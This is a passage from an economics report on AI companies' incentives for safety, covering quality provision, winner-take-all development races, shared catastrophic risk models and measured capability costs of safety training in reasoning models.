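Precautions that slow the model also benefit rivals, which pushes firms to take too few of them. In the earlier example, a firm that delays alone loses $125 million, of which $75 million goes to its rival. Suppose each firm that delayed also saved $80 million in accident costs. If both delayed, each would be $30 million better off, but a firm that delayed alone would lose $45 million, so neither would go first.

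### What the average buyer wants

A seller can choose the wrong level of safety even if it has no rivals. Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a monopolist may offer more or less quality than is best for it and its customers combined. Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum (2018) explain in *Quality overprovision in cable television markets* that this happens because the monopolist considers what extra quality is worth to the marginal buyer, the one closest to leaving, while the best level overall depends on what it is worth to the average buyer.

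Suppose an AI company charges every customer the same price and could add a precaution for $5 per customer per month. The average customer would pay $8 extra for it, but the customer closest to cancelling would pay only $2. The company can't raise the price by more than $2 without losing that customer, so it skips the precaution. If the two values were reversed, the company would add the precaution and raise the price by $8, and the average customer would pay $8 for something worth $2 to them.

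AI sellers could provide too little safety or too much. Heavy users who would never cancel may care most about reliability, in which case a seller would provide too little of it. But if the undecided customers are hospitals that worry about errors, a seller trying to win them over could provide more safety than its average customer wants to pay for.

Some buyers value quality without buying any more because of it. *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency* (Sibly, 2003) gives the example of water pressure. A household may be glad that the pressure is high enough to fight a fire, but it doesn't use more water as a result. In cases like this, a monopolist provides too little quality under fairly ordinary assumptions about costs. Safeguards meant to stop an AI model from helping someone build a weapon may be similar. Many users would presumably be glad to have them, but few would use the model more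 as a result.

Competition doesn't necessarily correct the error. Crawford and colleagues studied American cable television from 1997 to 2006, measuring quality by the number of channels in a package and giving more weight to expensive channels. They estimated that quality was 23% to 55%, and prices 33% to 74%, above the socially optimal level. Quality and prices were this high because satellite companies competed by offering large, expensive packages. Without those rivals, the cable companies would have offered too little quality.

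Smaller, cheaper packages would have roughly doubled the average cable customer's consumer surplus, the value a customer gets beyond what they pay. The comparison with AI safety is limited, because a precaution that buyers find excessive, unlike an extra sports channel, may still benefit people who never use the product by protecting them.

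## What changes when the first to finish takes everything?

When the first firm to finish takes everything, a firm gains nothing from precautions that customers like, because the fastest developer wins regardless of what buyers think of its product.

### Two meanings of "winner-take-all"

People use "winner-take-all" for two things that needn't go together. One is a large reward for a small lead, which means that decisiveness, r, is high. The other is a race in which only arrival time determines who leads, so the perceived-quality effect, q, is zero. In a market, buyers decide who leads, and they may care about safety.

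This example sets r at 10 to represent a market where buyers can compare AI models easily and switch at no cost. Two equal firms share $10 billion a year, as in the earlier examples. One spends $50 million on a precaution that customers like, which raises its attraction by 4%. Its share rises from 50% to 59.7%, worth an extra $968 million. A firm could win almost all of this market by being the safest seller.

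In this case, r is still 10, but the $10 billion goes to the first firm to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The popular precaution adds nothing to the firm's chance of winning. A precaution that slows the firm by 3% loses it about $756 million on average, the same amount as in the market.

A unit of safety split evenly between the two kinds of precaution earns the firm about $75 million in the market but costs it about $427 million in the race.

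### When a race works like a market

Under one common assumption about timing, a race gives a firm the same incentives as a market, even though the loser of a race gets nothing.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models firms that invest in research to be first with an invention. Each firm's investment determines its arrival rate, h. In any short period, a firm that hasn't finished has a chance of finishing equal to h times the length of the period. The time it takes to finish follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/h.

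If two firms have rates of 0.6 and 0.5 a year, they take 20 months and two years on average. On any given day, the first firm is 1.2 times as likely to finish as the second. If one of them does finish that day, the chance that it's the first firm is 0.6/1.1, or 54.5%. The same is true of every other day, so 54.5% is also the firm's chance of winning the race. With any number of firms,

$$P(\text{firm } i \text{ finishes first}) = \frac{h_i}{\sum_j h_j}$$

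This is the share formula with h in place of attraction and r equal to 1, but r can take other values. If doubling a firm's pace of work quadruples its arrival rate, r is 2.

A 54.5% chance of a $10 billion prize is worth $5.45 billion on average, the same as a 54.5% share of a $10 billion market. A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about its average payoff, would pay the same amount to raise its chance of winning or its market share by one percentage point. So if the same inputs determine both, the firm has the same reason to buy or skip a precaution whether the winner takes everything or firms split the market.

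*The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) identifies conditions under which patent races and research tournaments are exactly equivalent to rent-seeking contests, the standard model of firms lobbying for a prize. *Equivalent Contests* points out that economists can then apply results about one kind of contest to the others.

Giving everything to one winner therefore doesn't by itself make safety more expensive. The cost rises because customers' opinions no longer count.

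### The two-firm example as a race

The table reruns the standard example, in which a unit of safety costs $50 million, with the prize still at $10 billion and q set to zero for the race:

| Fraction of the unit that raises perceived quality (m) | Share contest, r = 1 | Race, r = 1 | Share contest, r = 2 | Race, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $125 million | $125 million | $200 million | $200 million |
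| 50% | $37.5 million | $87.5 million | $25 million | $125 million |
| 100% | −$50 million | $50 million | −$150 million | $50 million |

A precaution that only slows development hurts a firm equally in the market and in the race, because it doesn't attract customers. Precautions that do attract customers leave a firm worse off in the race than in the market. If a unit of safety spending is split evenly between the two kinds, the customers it attracts in the market offset part of the firm's loss, and they offset more when r is higher. In the race nothing offsets the loss, and a higher r only increases the harm from going slower.

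No mix breaks even in the race. A unit made up entirely of precautions that customers like still costs its full $50 million.

The prize for AGI might also be much larger than a year's profit from today's market, and the loss from slowing down grows in proportion to the prize. With a $100 billion prize and r at 1, the half-and-half unit costs $425 million.

Setting q to zero is probably too harsh. Popular precautions bring in revenue that a firm can spend on computing power, and AI companies keep selling products while they race. Suppose a firm has half of a $10 billion market and an even chance of winning a separate $10 billion prize, with r at 1 in both. The half-and-half unit gains it $12.5 million in the market and loses it $37.5 million in the race. The firm pays the unit's $50 million cost only once, so its net loss is $75 million. The share of safety spending that must attract customers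 for the spending to pay for itself rises from 71% in the market alone to 80%. With a $100 billion prize, it would be about 95%.

### Where the equivalence fails

Loury's firms prefer money sooner, and this makes a race slightly different from a market. If the interest rate is ρ and the rivals' arrival rates add up to a, a firm's prospect of winning a prize V is worth

$$V\,\frac{h}{h + a + \rho}$$

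The interest rate enters the formula in the same way as another rival's finishing rate. When both firms have a finishing rate of 0.5 a year and interest is 10%, each still wins half the time, but that chance is worth only 45.5% of the prize today. A firm that slows down alone by 3% loses about $75 million, much as before. If both slow down by 3%, each loses about $13 million, whereas in the share formula equal slowdowns cancel out.

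The exponential distribution also implies that a firm that has worked for ten years is no closer to finishing than one that started this morning and works at the same rate. Doraszelski (2003) notes that the knowledge firms have built up then has no effect on how hard they work now. Multistage models add intermediate steps, so one firm can be ahead of another.

Progress in AI seems to build on itself, so the steps probably matter. If two firms make breakthroughs at the same average rate and need two in order to win, the first to make one has a 75% chance of winning, because its rival must then make two before the leader makes another. Luck also evens out somewhat over two steps, which makes speed more valuable. From a level start, a firm that works 3% more slowly throughout loses about $113 million in expected winnings from a $10 billion prize, compared with $75 million when there is only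 one step. For small differences in speed, the two-step race behaves as if r were 1.5.

Firms may not be risk-neutral. Half of a $10 billion market gives a company a steady income, while an even chance of winning the whole market leaves it with nothing half the time. A cautious company would value the race below its average payoff. A company that will go bankrupt without a big win might value it above that average.

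### A race that the slightly faster team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known model of an AI race with an extreme form of winner-take-all. In this model, extra safety can only lower a team's chance of finishing first, and even the smallest lead guarantees a win.

Each of n teams has a random capability x, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

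A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e·s. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, the cut makes disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost balance when

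$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. A high μ makes teams safer because differences in ability then usually decide the race, and cutting corners gains little.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's advantage over the second team. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. It gets at most s − Δ if it overtakes and (1 − e)s if it stays behind. It prefers to stay behind as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and disaster follows 70% of the time.

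The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In these cases, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, more information. Two teams that know nothing are perfectly safe, because neither has any reason to think it needs to take risks. Once they can see each other's capabilities, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

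Enmity depends partly on how much of the prize the winner keeps. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modeled a pledge by all the firms to donate part of any enormous profits. If every firm pledges half the prize and considers a donation 20% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.56. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 then chooses a safety level of 0.54 instead of 0.3.

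### The payoff cliff

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, attributes most of the danger in this model to the rule that even the smallest lead wins, rather than to racing itself.

The post starts with two players who have equal resources and divide them between capability and safety. Whoever spends more on capability wins. If both spend 60% on capability, either can guarantee a win by moving to 60.1%, which makes its AI only very slightly less safe. A player's payoff therefore jumps as soon as it outspends the other, and the small increase is always worthwhile because, in the post's words, "finite always beats infinitesimal". The other player then has the same reason to spend a little more.

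The post then removes the cliff by letting the player that spends less on capability get lucky and win. Write p for the first player's chance of winning, and s₁ and s₂ for the chances that each player's AI would be safe. A safe AI built by the rival is worth a fraction w of what the player's own would be worth, and an unsafe AI is worth nothing. The player's expected payoff is then

$$p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,w\,s_2$$

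Moving some resources from safety to capability raises p and lowers s₁. It increases the expected payoff only if

$$\frac{\text{proportional fall in } s_1}{\text{proportional rise in } p} < 1 - w\,\frac{s_2}{s_1}$$

The right-hand side is the fraction of expected value that the player loses when the rival wins. With a cliff, a tiny shift in resources raises p a lot, so the left-hand side is almost zero and the player nearly always cuts safety. Without a cliff, whether the player cuts safety depends on the specific numbers.

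A more decisive race (a higher r) can lead a firm to drop a precaution. Suppose that dropping it makes the firm 3% faster and lowers the chance that its AI is safe from 90% to 89.1%, a proportional fall of 1%. The firm has an even chance of winning, its rival is equally safe, and the firm values the rival's success half as much as its own, so the right-hand side is 0.5. When r is 1, the extra speed raises the firm's chance of winning by 1.5% of its current value. The left-hand side is 1/1.5, or 0.67, which is above 0.5, so the firm keeps the precaution. When r is 2, the gain doubles to 3%, the left-hand side falls to 0.33, and the firm drops the precaution.

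If the rival is so careful that its AI is three times as likely to be safe as the firm's own, and w is still a half, the right-hand side is −0.5. Going faster would then hurt the firm even if speed were extremely effective, because the firm would do better if the rival won.

The post also considers a reckless rival that will probably win and probably build an unsafe AI. A commenter found a mistake in the original calculation, and the post's author agreed with the correction. The corrected example assumes that the firm doesn't mind who builds a safe AI, and that copying the rival's methods would steadily raise the firm's chance of winning to a half and lower its safety to the rival's level. The firm should then move resources towards capability only while its chance of winning is below a quarter.

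For example, suppose a firm has a 10% chance of winning and its AI would be safe with probability 90%, while its rival's AI would be safe with probability 30%. The overall chance of a safe AI is 36%. If the firm goes three eighths of the way towards copying its rival, its chance of winning rises to 25% and the overall chance of a safe AI rises to about 39%. If it copies the rival completely, the overall chance falls to 30%. So "we must race because our rivals are reckless" can be a sound argument for a firm that is far behind, but it only justifies going part of the way towards copying them.

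Another commenter doubted that payoff cliffs are common, because firms don't know who will win and the one that comes second may still earn a good deal. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) supports the first point by adding chance to a two-player version of Armstrong and colleagues' race. The original race is the case of infinite decisiveness, where chance plays no part. For most settings of the model, a more decisive race is at least as dangerous as a less decisive one.

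The harm from information also depends mostly on the assumption that the smallest lead guarantees a win. In the version where chance affects who wins, publishing everyone's capabilities leads some players to cut safety because they learn they have a close rival, and others to compete less because they learn the gap is wide. At moderate decisiveness the second effect is often larger, so publishing capabilities tends to make the race safer than letting each player know only its own. The 2013 model is therefore a poor general argument for secrecy between AI companies.

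### More firms and more speed

A firm with fixed computing power and a fixed number of researchers can't increase both speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that must divide scarce resources this way. More speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while more safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

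If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

The share formula suggests one reason. When r is 1, going 3% faster raises a firm's chance of winning by about 1.5% of its current value if there are two equal firms, and by about 2.7% if there are ten. Speed therefore brings a larger proportional gain in a crowded race, so a firm there gives up more safety for it.

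Loury's model seems to show the opposite, with each firm investing less when it has more rivals. The invention still arrives sooner because more firms are trying. But Loury's firms keep the money they don't invest, and they have no safety budget to cut in order to invest more.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Firms keep racing above that level, even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

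Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources also reduce the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, but increase it once the number of firms passes the same point. A limit on computing power could therefore make a small field of developers less safe.

### An experiment with a £2 prize

These models assume that firms calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race like this. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a new technology.

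In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, but if only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round onwards, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

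In this game, a small lead can sharply increase a player's payoff. In a nine-round race (the average length) with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once and the other doesn't respond, that player gets half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. With a 10% risk of a setback, the player's expected payoff is about 99 points.

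The researchers analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people, leaving out the first round. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers added the 10% group later. They had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held.

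The rival's last move was the best predictor of a participant's choice. The odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. A participant with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, so people who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded participants' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, leaders were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for this pattern only after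 their original predictions had failed.

Every group competed for the same winner-take-all prize, so the experiment can't show how much less often people would have chosen Unsafe if the loser had kept a share. It also had no customers, and players gained nothing from being seen to choose Safe. Players could watch each other's every move. AI companies can't, and they may find it harder to copy a rival's recklessness when they aren't sure how reckless the rival is.

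## What changes when one firm's accident would harm all of them?

The cost formula so far includes a firm's safety spending and the customers the firm gains or loses. It leaves out what the firm would lose in a disaster, including one that a rival causes.

AI companies already worry that another firm's accident could hurt them. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors about a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have privately rehearsed for a political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely trigger is a large cyberattack that cuts off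 banking, the internet or even power and water. Their planners assume that Democrats in Congress would then move quickly to shut down AI, which would stop careful firms as well as careless ones.

Shared accident risk is the chance that one developer's failure harms every developer. It gives even a selfish firm a reason to pay for precautions that customers never notice.

### The firm's own loss

Let f be the fall in the chance of a disaster from one more unit of safety, and L what the firm itself would lose in that disaster. The net marginal cost of safety becomes

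$$c - V\,r\,p(1-p)\,[\,mq-(1-m)d\,] - f L$$

In the standard example, a unit that only slows the model costs a firm $125 million, made up of a $50 million outlay and $75 million in lost business. Suppose the unit also lowers the chance of an industry-wide disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and the disaster would destroy both firms, each worth $50 billion. The firm then saves $50 million on average, so its net cost falls to $75 million.

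The firm still won't buy the unit, because it counts only the $50 million it would save itself. Its rival would also save $50 million, and if the disaster would do $900 billion of damage to everyone else, the public would save $900 million. The total benefit is $1 billion, of which the firm counts only 5%.

The firm would pay for this precaution only if it lowered the risk by at least 0.25 percentage points. For society as a whole, 0.005 points would be enough to justify the outlay, because the $75 million in lost business goes to the rival. (This ignores what customers lose by having a weaker model.)

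The gap grows with the size of the disaster, because a firm can't lose more than it is worth. If the damage to everyone else were $9 trillion, the firm would still count only $50 million. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else.

Reducing AI risk can be worth a great deal to the public. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year.

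### Polborn's model

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) asks how much restraint competing firms choose when a disaster would hit all of them. Each of N firms chooses x, which measures how loosely it restrains its technology. For an AI company, x might be how much it lets its models do without human approval. A higher x makes the technology stronger.

Somewhere there is a level of x that triggers a disaster, but nobody knows where. The loosest firm is the first to cross it, so the risk depends only on the highest x that any firm chooses. Write F(x_max) for that risk. If there is no disaster, the share formula divides the prize. Firm i's expected payoff is

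$$U_i = [1-F(x_{\max})]\,\frac{x_i^{\,r}}{\sum_j x_j^{\,r}}\,\pi_i \;-\; F(x_{\max})$$

Here every firm loses 1 in a disaster, and π is the value of the whole prize on the same scale. If π is 0.1, a firm would lose ten times as much in a disaster as it could gain by winning. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, wrote that accepting Nazi rule would be better than taking any chance of ending humanity, which, taken literally, means that π is 0.

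All the firms end up equally loose. Any firm more careful than the loosest will relax to that firm's level, because doing so wins it a larger share of the prize without changing the risk.

This holds even if the firms have different values of π. The firm that wants the prize most determines how much risk they all take, and the others follow because holding back would not protect anyone.

Now suppose all the firms are level and one considers loosening by another 1%. Its share rises by r·p(1−p) percentage points, as in the earlier derivation, and with N equal firms p(1−p) is (N−1)/N². But the risk rises too, and in a disaster the firm loses 1 plus the π/N it expected to win. It stays put only if

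$$\frac{N-1}{N^2}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1+\pi/N}\; r \;\le\; \varepsilon(x)$$

The left-hand side is the pressure to loosen restraint. On the right, ε is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding disaster falls when restraint loosens by 1%. For example, if that chance falls from 60% to 58.8%, ε is 2.

With two firms and a prize equal to the disaster loss, π is 1 and the pressure is ¼ × 1/1.5 × r, or one sixth of the decisiveness r. The pressure is therefore 0.17 when r is 1 and 0.33 when r is 2.

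### A small prize can still lead to recklessness

Polborn works through a case in which the risk rises in proportion to x. The least risky equilibrium then has a disaster risk equal to the pressure divided by one plus the pressure. For two firms, this gives the following risks, provided that dropping all restraint would be more dangerous still:

| Decisiveness (r) | Disaster risk, prize equal to the loss | Disaster risk, prize a tenth of the loss |
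|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 2% |
| 2 | 25% | 5% |
| 10 | 63% | 19% |
| 30 | 83% | 42% |

When r is 10 and the prize is a tenth of the loss from a disaster, each firm accepts a 19% risk of disaster for an even chance of the prize, which leaves both firms worse off than if the technology didn't exist.

The firms drop restraint in small steps. When r is 10, a firm that loosens by 1% more than its rival gains about 2.5 percentage points of the prize. That gain is worth about 0.25% of the disaster loss, so the firm takes the step if it raises the risk of disaster by less than about 0.25 percentage points. The rival then matches it, which cancels the gain in share but leaves the extra risk. A higher r makes each step more profitable but no more dangerous, so for any prize, however small, there is some r at which the firms drop all restraint.

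The table may also be too optimistic. Dropping all restraint is an equilibrium in this model for every value of r, because a firm gains nothing by being careful when its rival has no restraint. Polborn notes that players may settle on the best equilibrium if they choose in turn, each seeing the previous player's choice.

More firms usually make this race safer. When the prize for winning equals the loss from a disaster, the pressure to cut safety is the same with two firms as with three, and about half as strong with ten. With more competitors, a slightly less safe product is less likely to win, but a disaster would harm the firm just as much. In the later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, more firms make the race less safe because they divide a fixed pool of resources.

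Polborn's result depends heavily on the assumption that only the firm with the loosest safety standards affects the overall risk. That assumption fits the old fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, where a second bomb of the same size would add no risk. AI firms could probably fail in different ways, in which case each additional firm would add some risk.

### Does the size of the disaster deter anyone?

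In Polborn's model, firms are more careful when a disaster would be worse, though sometimes not by much. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race to deploy AGI first, the severity of the disaster may have no effect on how careful firms are.

Suppose an unready system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, whoever deploys it. A firm that deploys has an 80% chance of winning the prize. If it waits and its rival deploys, it gets no prize and still faces the 20% risk. Deploying is then better however bad the disaster would be, because the firm's expected loss from the disaster is the same either way. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which firms deploy despite a negative expected value, and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse.

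Fudenberg and Koh reach almost the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, so if one slows down, the other may too. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle. At low risk both firms race, at intermediate risk they may either race or hold back, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium.

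For example, suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 6% a year, and that safety research advances at half the speed of a full race. Suppose also that the firms start level, at the edge of what is safe. If racing carries an effective disaster rate below 3% a year, both firms do better racing forever than keeping pace with safety research. Above that rate, both would prefer to hold back together. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and point out that firms that cared about the wider damage would hold back more easily.

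The two papers differ mainly on what happens if a firm waits. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will keep going. That assumption seems right if the rival can't see the pause or doesn't believe it will last. Fudenberg and Koh find that holding back becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities before releasing them, as AI companies often do.

### Adding customers who value restraint

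Polborn's firms gain nothing from being seen as careful. The extension below, which is this report's own, adds buyers who value restraint.

Suppose that loosening by 1% raises a firm's odds of winning customers by r% because the product is stronger, but lowers them by κ% because buyers trust it less. The share formula becomes

$$p_i = \frac{x_i^{\,r-\kappa}}{\sum_j x_j^{\,r-\kappa}}$$

The only change to Polborn's condition is that r − κ replaces r. For two firms, when the prize equals the loss, the pressure to loosen is (r − κ)/6. If r is 2, raising κ from 0 to 1.5 lowers this pressure from 0.33 to 0.08. If risk rises in proportion to x, the disaster risk falls from 25% to about 8%.

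If κ is larger than r, a firm wins customers by tightening restraint, so each firm tries to be more careful than its rival. Dropping all restraint is then no longer an equilibrium, which removes the worst outcome in Polborn's model. A κ smaller than r can't remove that outcome.

Taken literally, this implies that firms would keep tightening restraints until their products could do nothing at all. Nobody would buy those products, so κ must fall as restraint increases. Firms would stop gaining from further restraint when κ equals r, because buyers would then value a little more restraint exactly as much as the capability it removes.

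That point could come well before the product is safe for everyone else. Buyers can appreciate restraint that prevents invented facts or leaked data, because it protects them directly. But in this model the risk of a disaster depends on the least careful firm, so switching to a more careful one doesn't make a customer any safer from disaster. κ is therefore likely to be sizable only when restraint also makes the product better for its user, and it is zero in a pure race to AGI. A later section covers how much buyers value such restraint.

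### What makes slowing down so hard?

Gan divides a developer's reluctance to slow down into parts due to discounting, harm to others and the contest itself. Gan measures this reluctance as a hurdle, which is how much a month's delay would have to reduce the hazard before a firm would accept it. The hazard is the risk of catastrophe added up month by month.

For three firms that choose separately, the hurdle is

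$$\rho + (N-1)\rho + (N-1)\,b\,\varphi$$

where ρ is the monthly discount rate, φ is the prize's share of everything the industry would be worth, and b is how strongly an earlier arrival improves a firm's odds of winning. Gan sets ρ at 0.25%, φ at one half and b at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by 2.5. The hurdle comes to about 8.3% a month:

- Discounting adds 0.25%, because every firm prefers its payoff sooner.
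- Harm to others adds 0.50%. A firm that slows down makes all three safer but counts only the benefit to itself.
- The contest adds 7.5%, because a firm that delays alone is less likely to win.

If a common rule slowed all three firms, only the 0.25% would remain. "Others" means the two rivals. The calculation excludes losses to the public, so a hurdle based on what is best for society would probably be even lower.

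The 7.5% comes from a hypothetical scenario rather than a measurement. In the scenario, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field within 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. The firms devote half of their computing power to making models more capable, and Gan chooses b so that the firms in Gan's model do the same. The exercise shows that if firms really raced that hard at that much risk, impatience and indifference to their rivals' losses could explain very little of their racing.

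The next table shows what happens in the model when either force is removed:

| Forces at work | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on capability | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, harm to others and contest | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Discounting and contest | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Discounting and harm to others | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Discounting only (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

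Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If the firms first start counting the harm to each other, removing the contest eliminates only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A firm that delays alone for a month loses 2.5% in the contest, but it counts only a third of the safety that its delay provides, so the loss affects its decision as much as a 7.5% loss would if it counted all of that safety.

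The contest's share of the gap in risk also depends on the assumed danger. If racing carried a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the hurdle would be 1.7% a month, and the contest would explain 44% of the gap instead of 65%, averaged over both orders of removal. Below a risk of about 12%, no value of b makes the firms choose the assumed speed, because discounting and harm to others would already make them go faster.

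Gan's model leaves customers out of the firms' payoffs, so no precaution can win sales, and it fixes safety research at 5% of computing power. Raising that share to 25% for every firm lowers the risk only to 54%, partly because the firms respond by racing faster. With safety research at 25% and a shared rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

One firm's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule for everyone. If a single firm slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita suggests in the Harris School of Public Policy article that firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to give up safety to keep pace with rivals.

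## Which precautions slow or weaken AI models, and by how much?

In the examples so far, each unit of safety that slows a model makes it 3% less attractive to buyers. Measured losses range from nothing to about two thirds of a model's test score. The largest come from crude safety training of small research models. For products on sale, the two best measurements are losses of about five and ten percentage points on particular tests. One of those tests covers hacking, which few customers need.

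### From a test score to capability drag

A fall in a test score isn't the same as capability drag, d, which is the proportional fall in a firm's attraction. Buyers mind a loss only if they use the ability that suffers. A rough conversion is

$$d \approx \sum_k w_k\,\ell_k$$

where ℓ is the proportional loss in an ability and w is that ability's weight in buyers' choices.

If safety training lowers a model's instruction-following score by 19%, and instruction following accounts for 30% of what buyers care about, then d is 5.7%. With r at 1, one of two equal firms in a $10 billion market would lose about $143 million a year in business. If removing dangerous data lowers a model's hacking ability by 10%, and hacking accounts for 1% of what buyers care about, then d is 0.1% and the firm would lose $2.5 million a year. The 19% and 10% figures are close to real measurements described below, but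 the 30% and 1% weights are invented.

### What safety training costs

Safety training comes late in a model's development. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for safe answers, and hopes that it keeps its other skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes some loss of those skills, known as the safety tax, as inevitable, but that claim now looks too strong.

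Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, credit Askell and colleagues with the first study of the problem, in 2021. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, describe how OpenAI reduced the losses in its InstructGPT model in 2022. During training, OpenAI kept mixing in the kind of text the model had first learned from, which took more computing power.

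Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and training a model to do this can undo its earlier safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. It gave harmful answers to 60% of a set of harmful questions, compared with 17% for the ordinary model it was built from.

The researchers then trained it on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses, using either of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, each response is a short, fixed passage of thinking followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the responses include long passages of reasoning about the request.

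| | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME24) | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| Other mathematics (MATH500) | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| Average of the three | 63.4% | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |

After DirectRefusal training, the model's average score was below the 40.8% that the ordinary model had scored before it was trained to reason. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight processors, so it cost very little money, and almost all of the downside was lost capability.

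The loss depends partly on how well the safety data suit the model. A second model, made by DeepSeek, lost only one point on the science test after SafeChain training. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because SafeChain's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model. But the training also improved its safety less, reducing harmful answers only from 51% to 42%. A third model lost eight points on the science test and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before.

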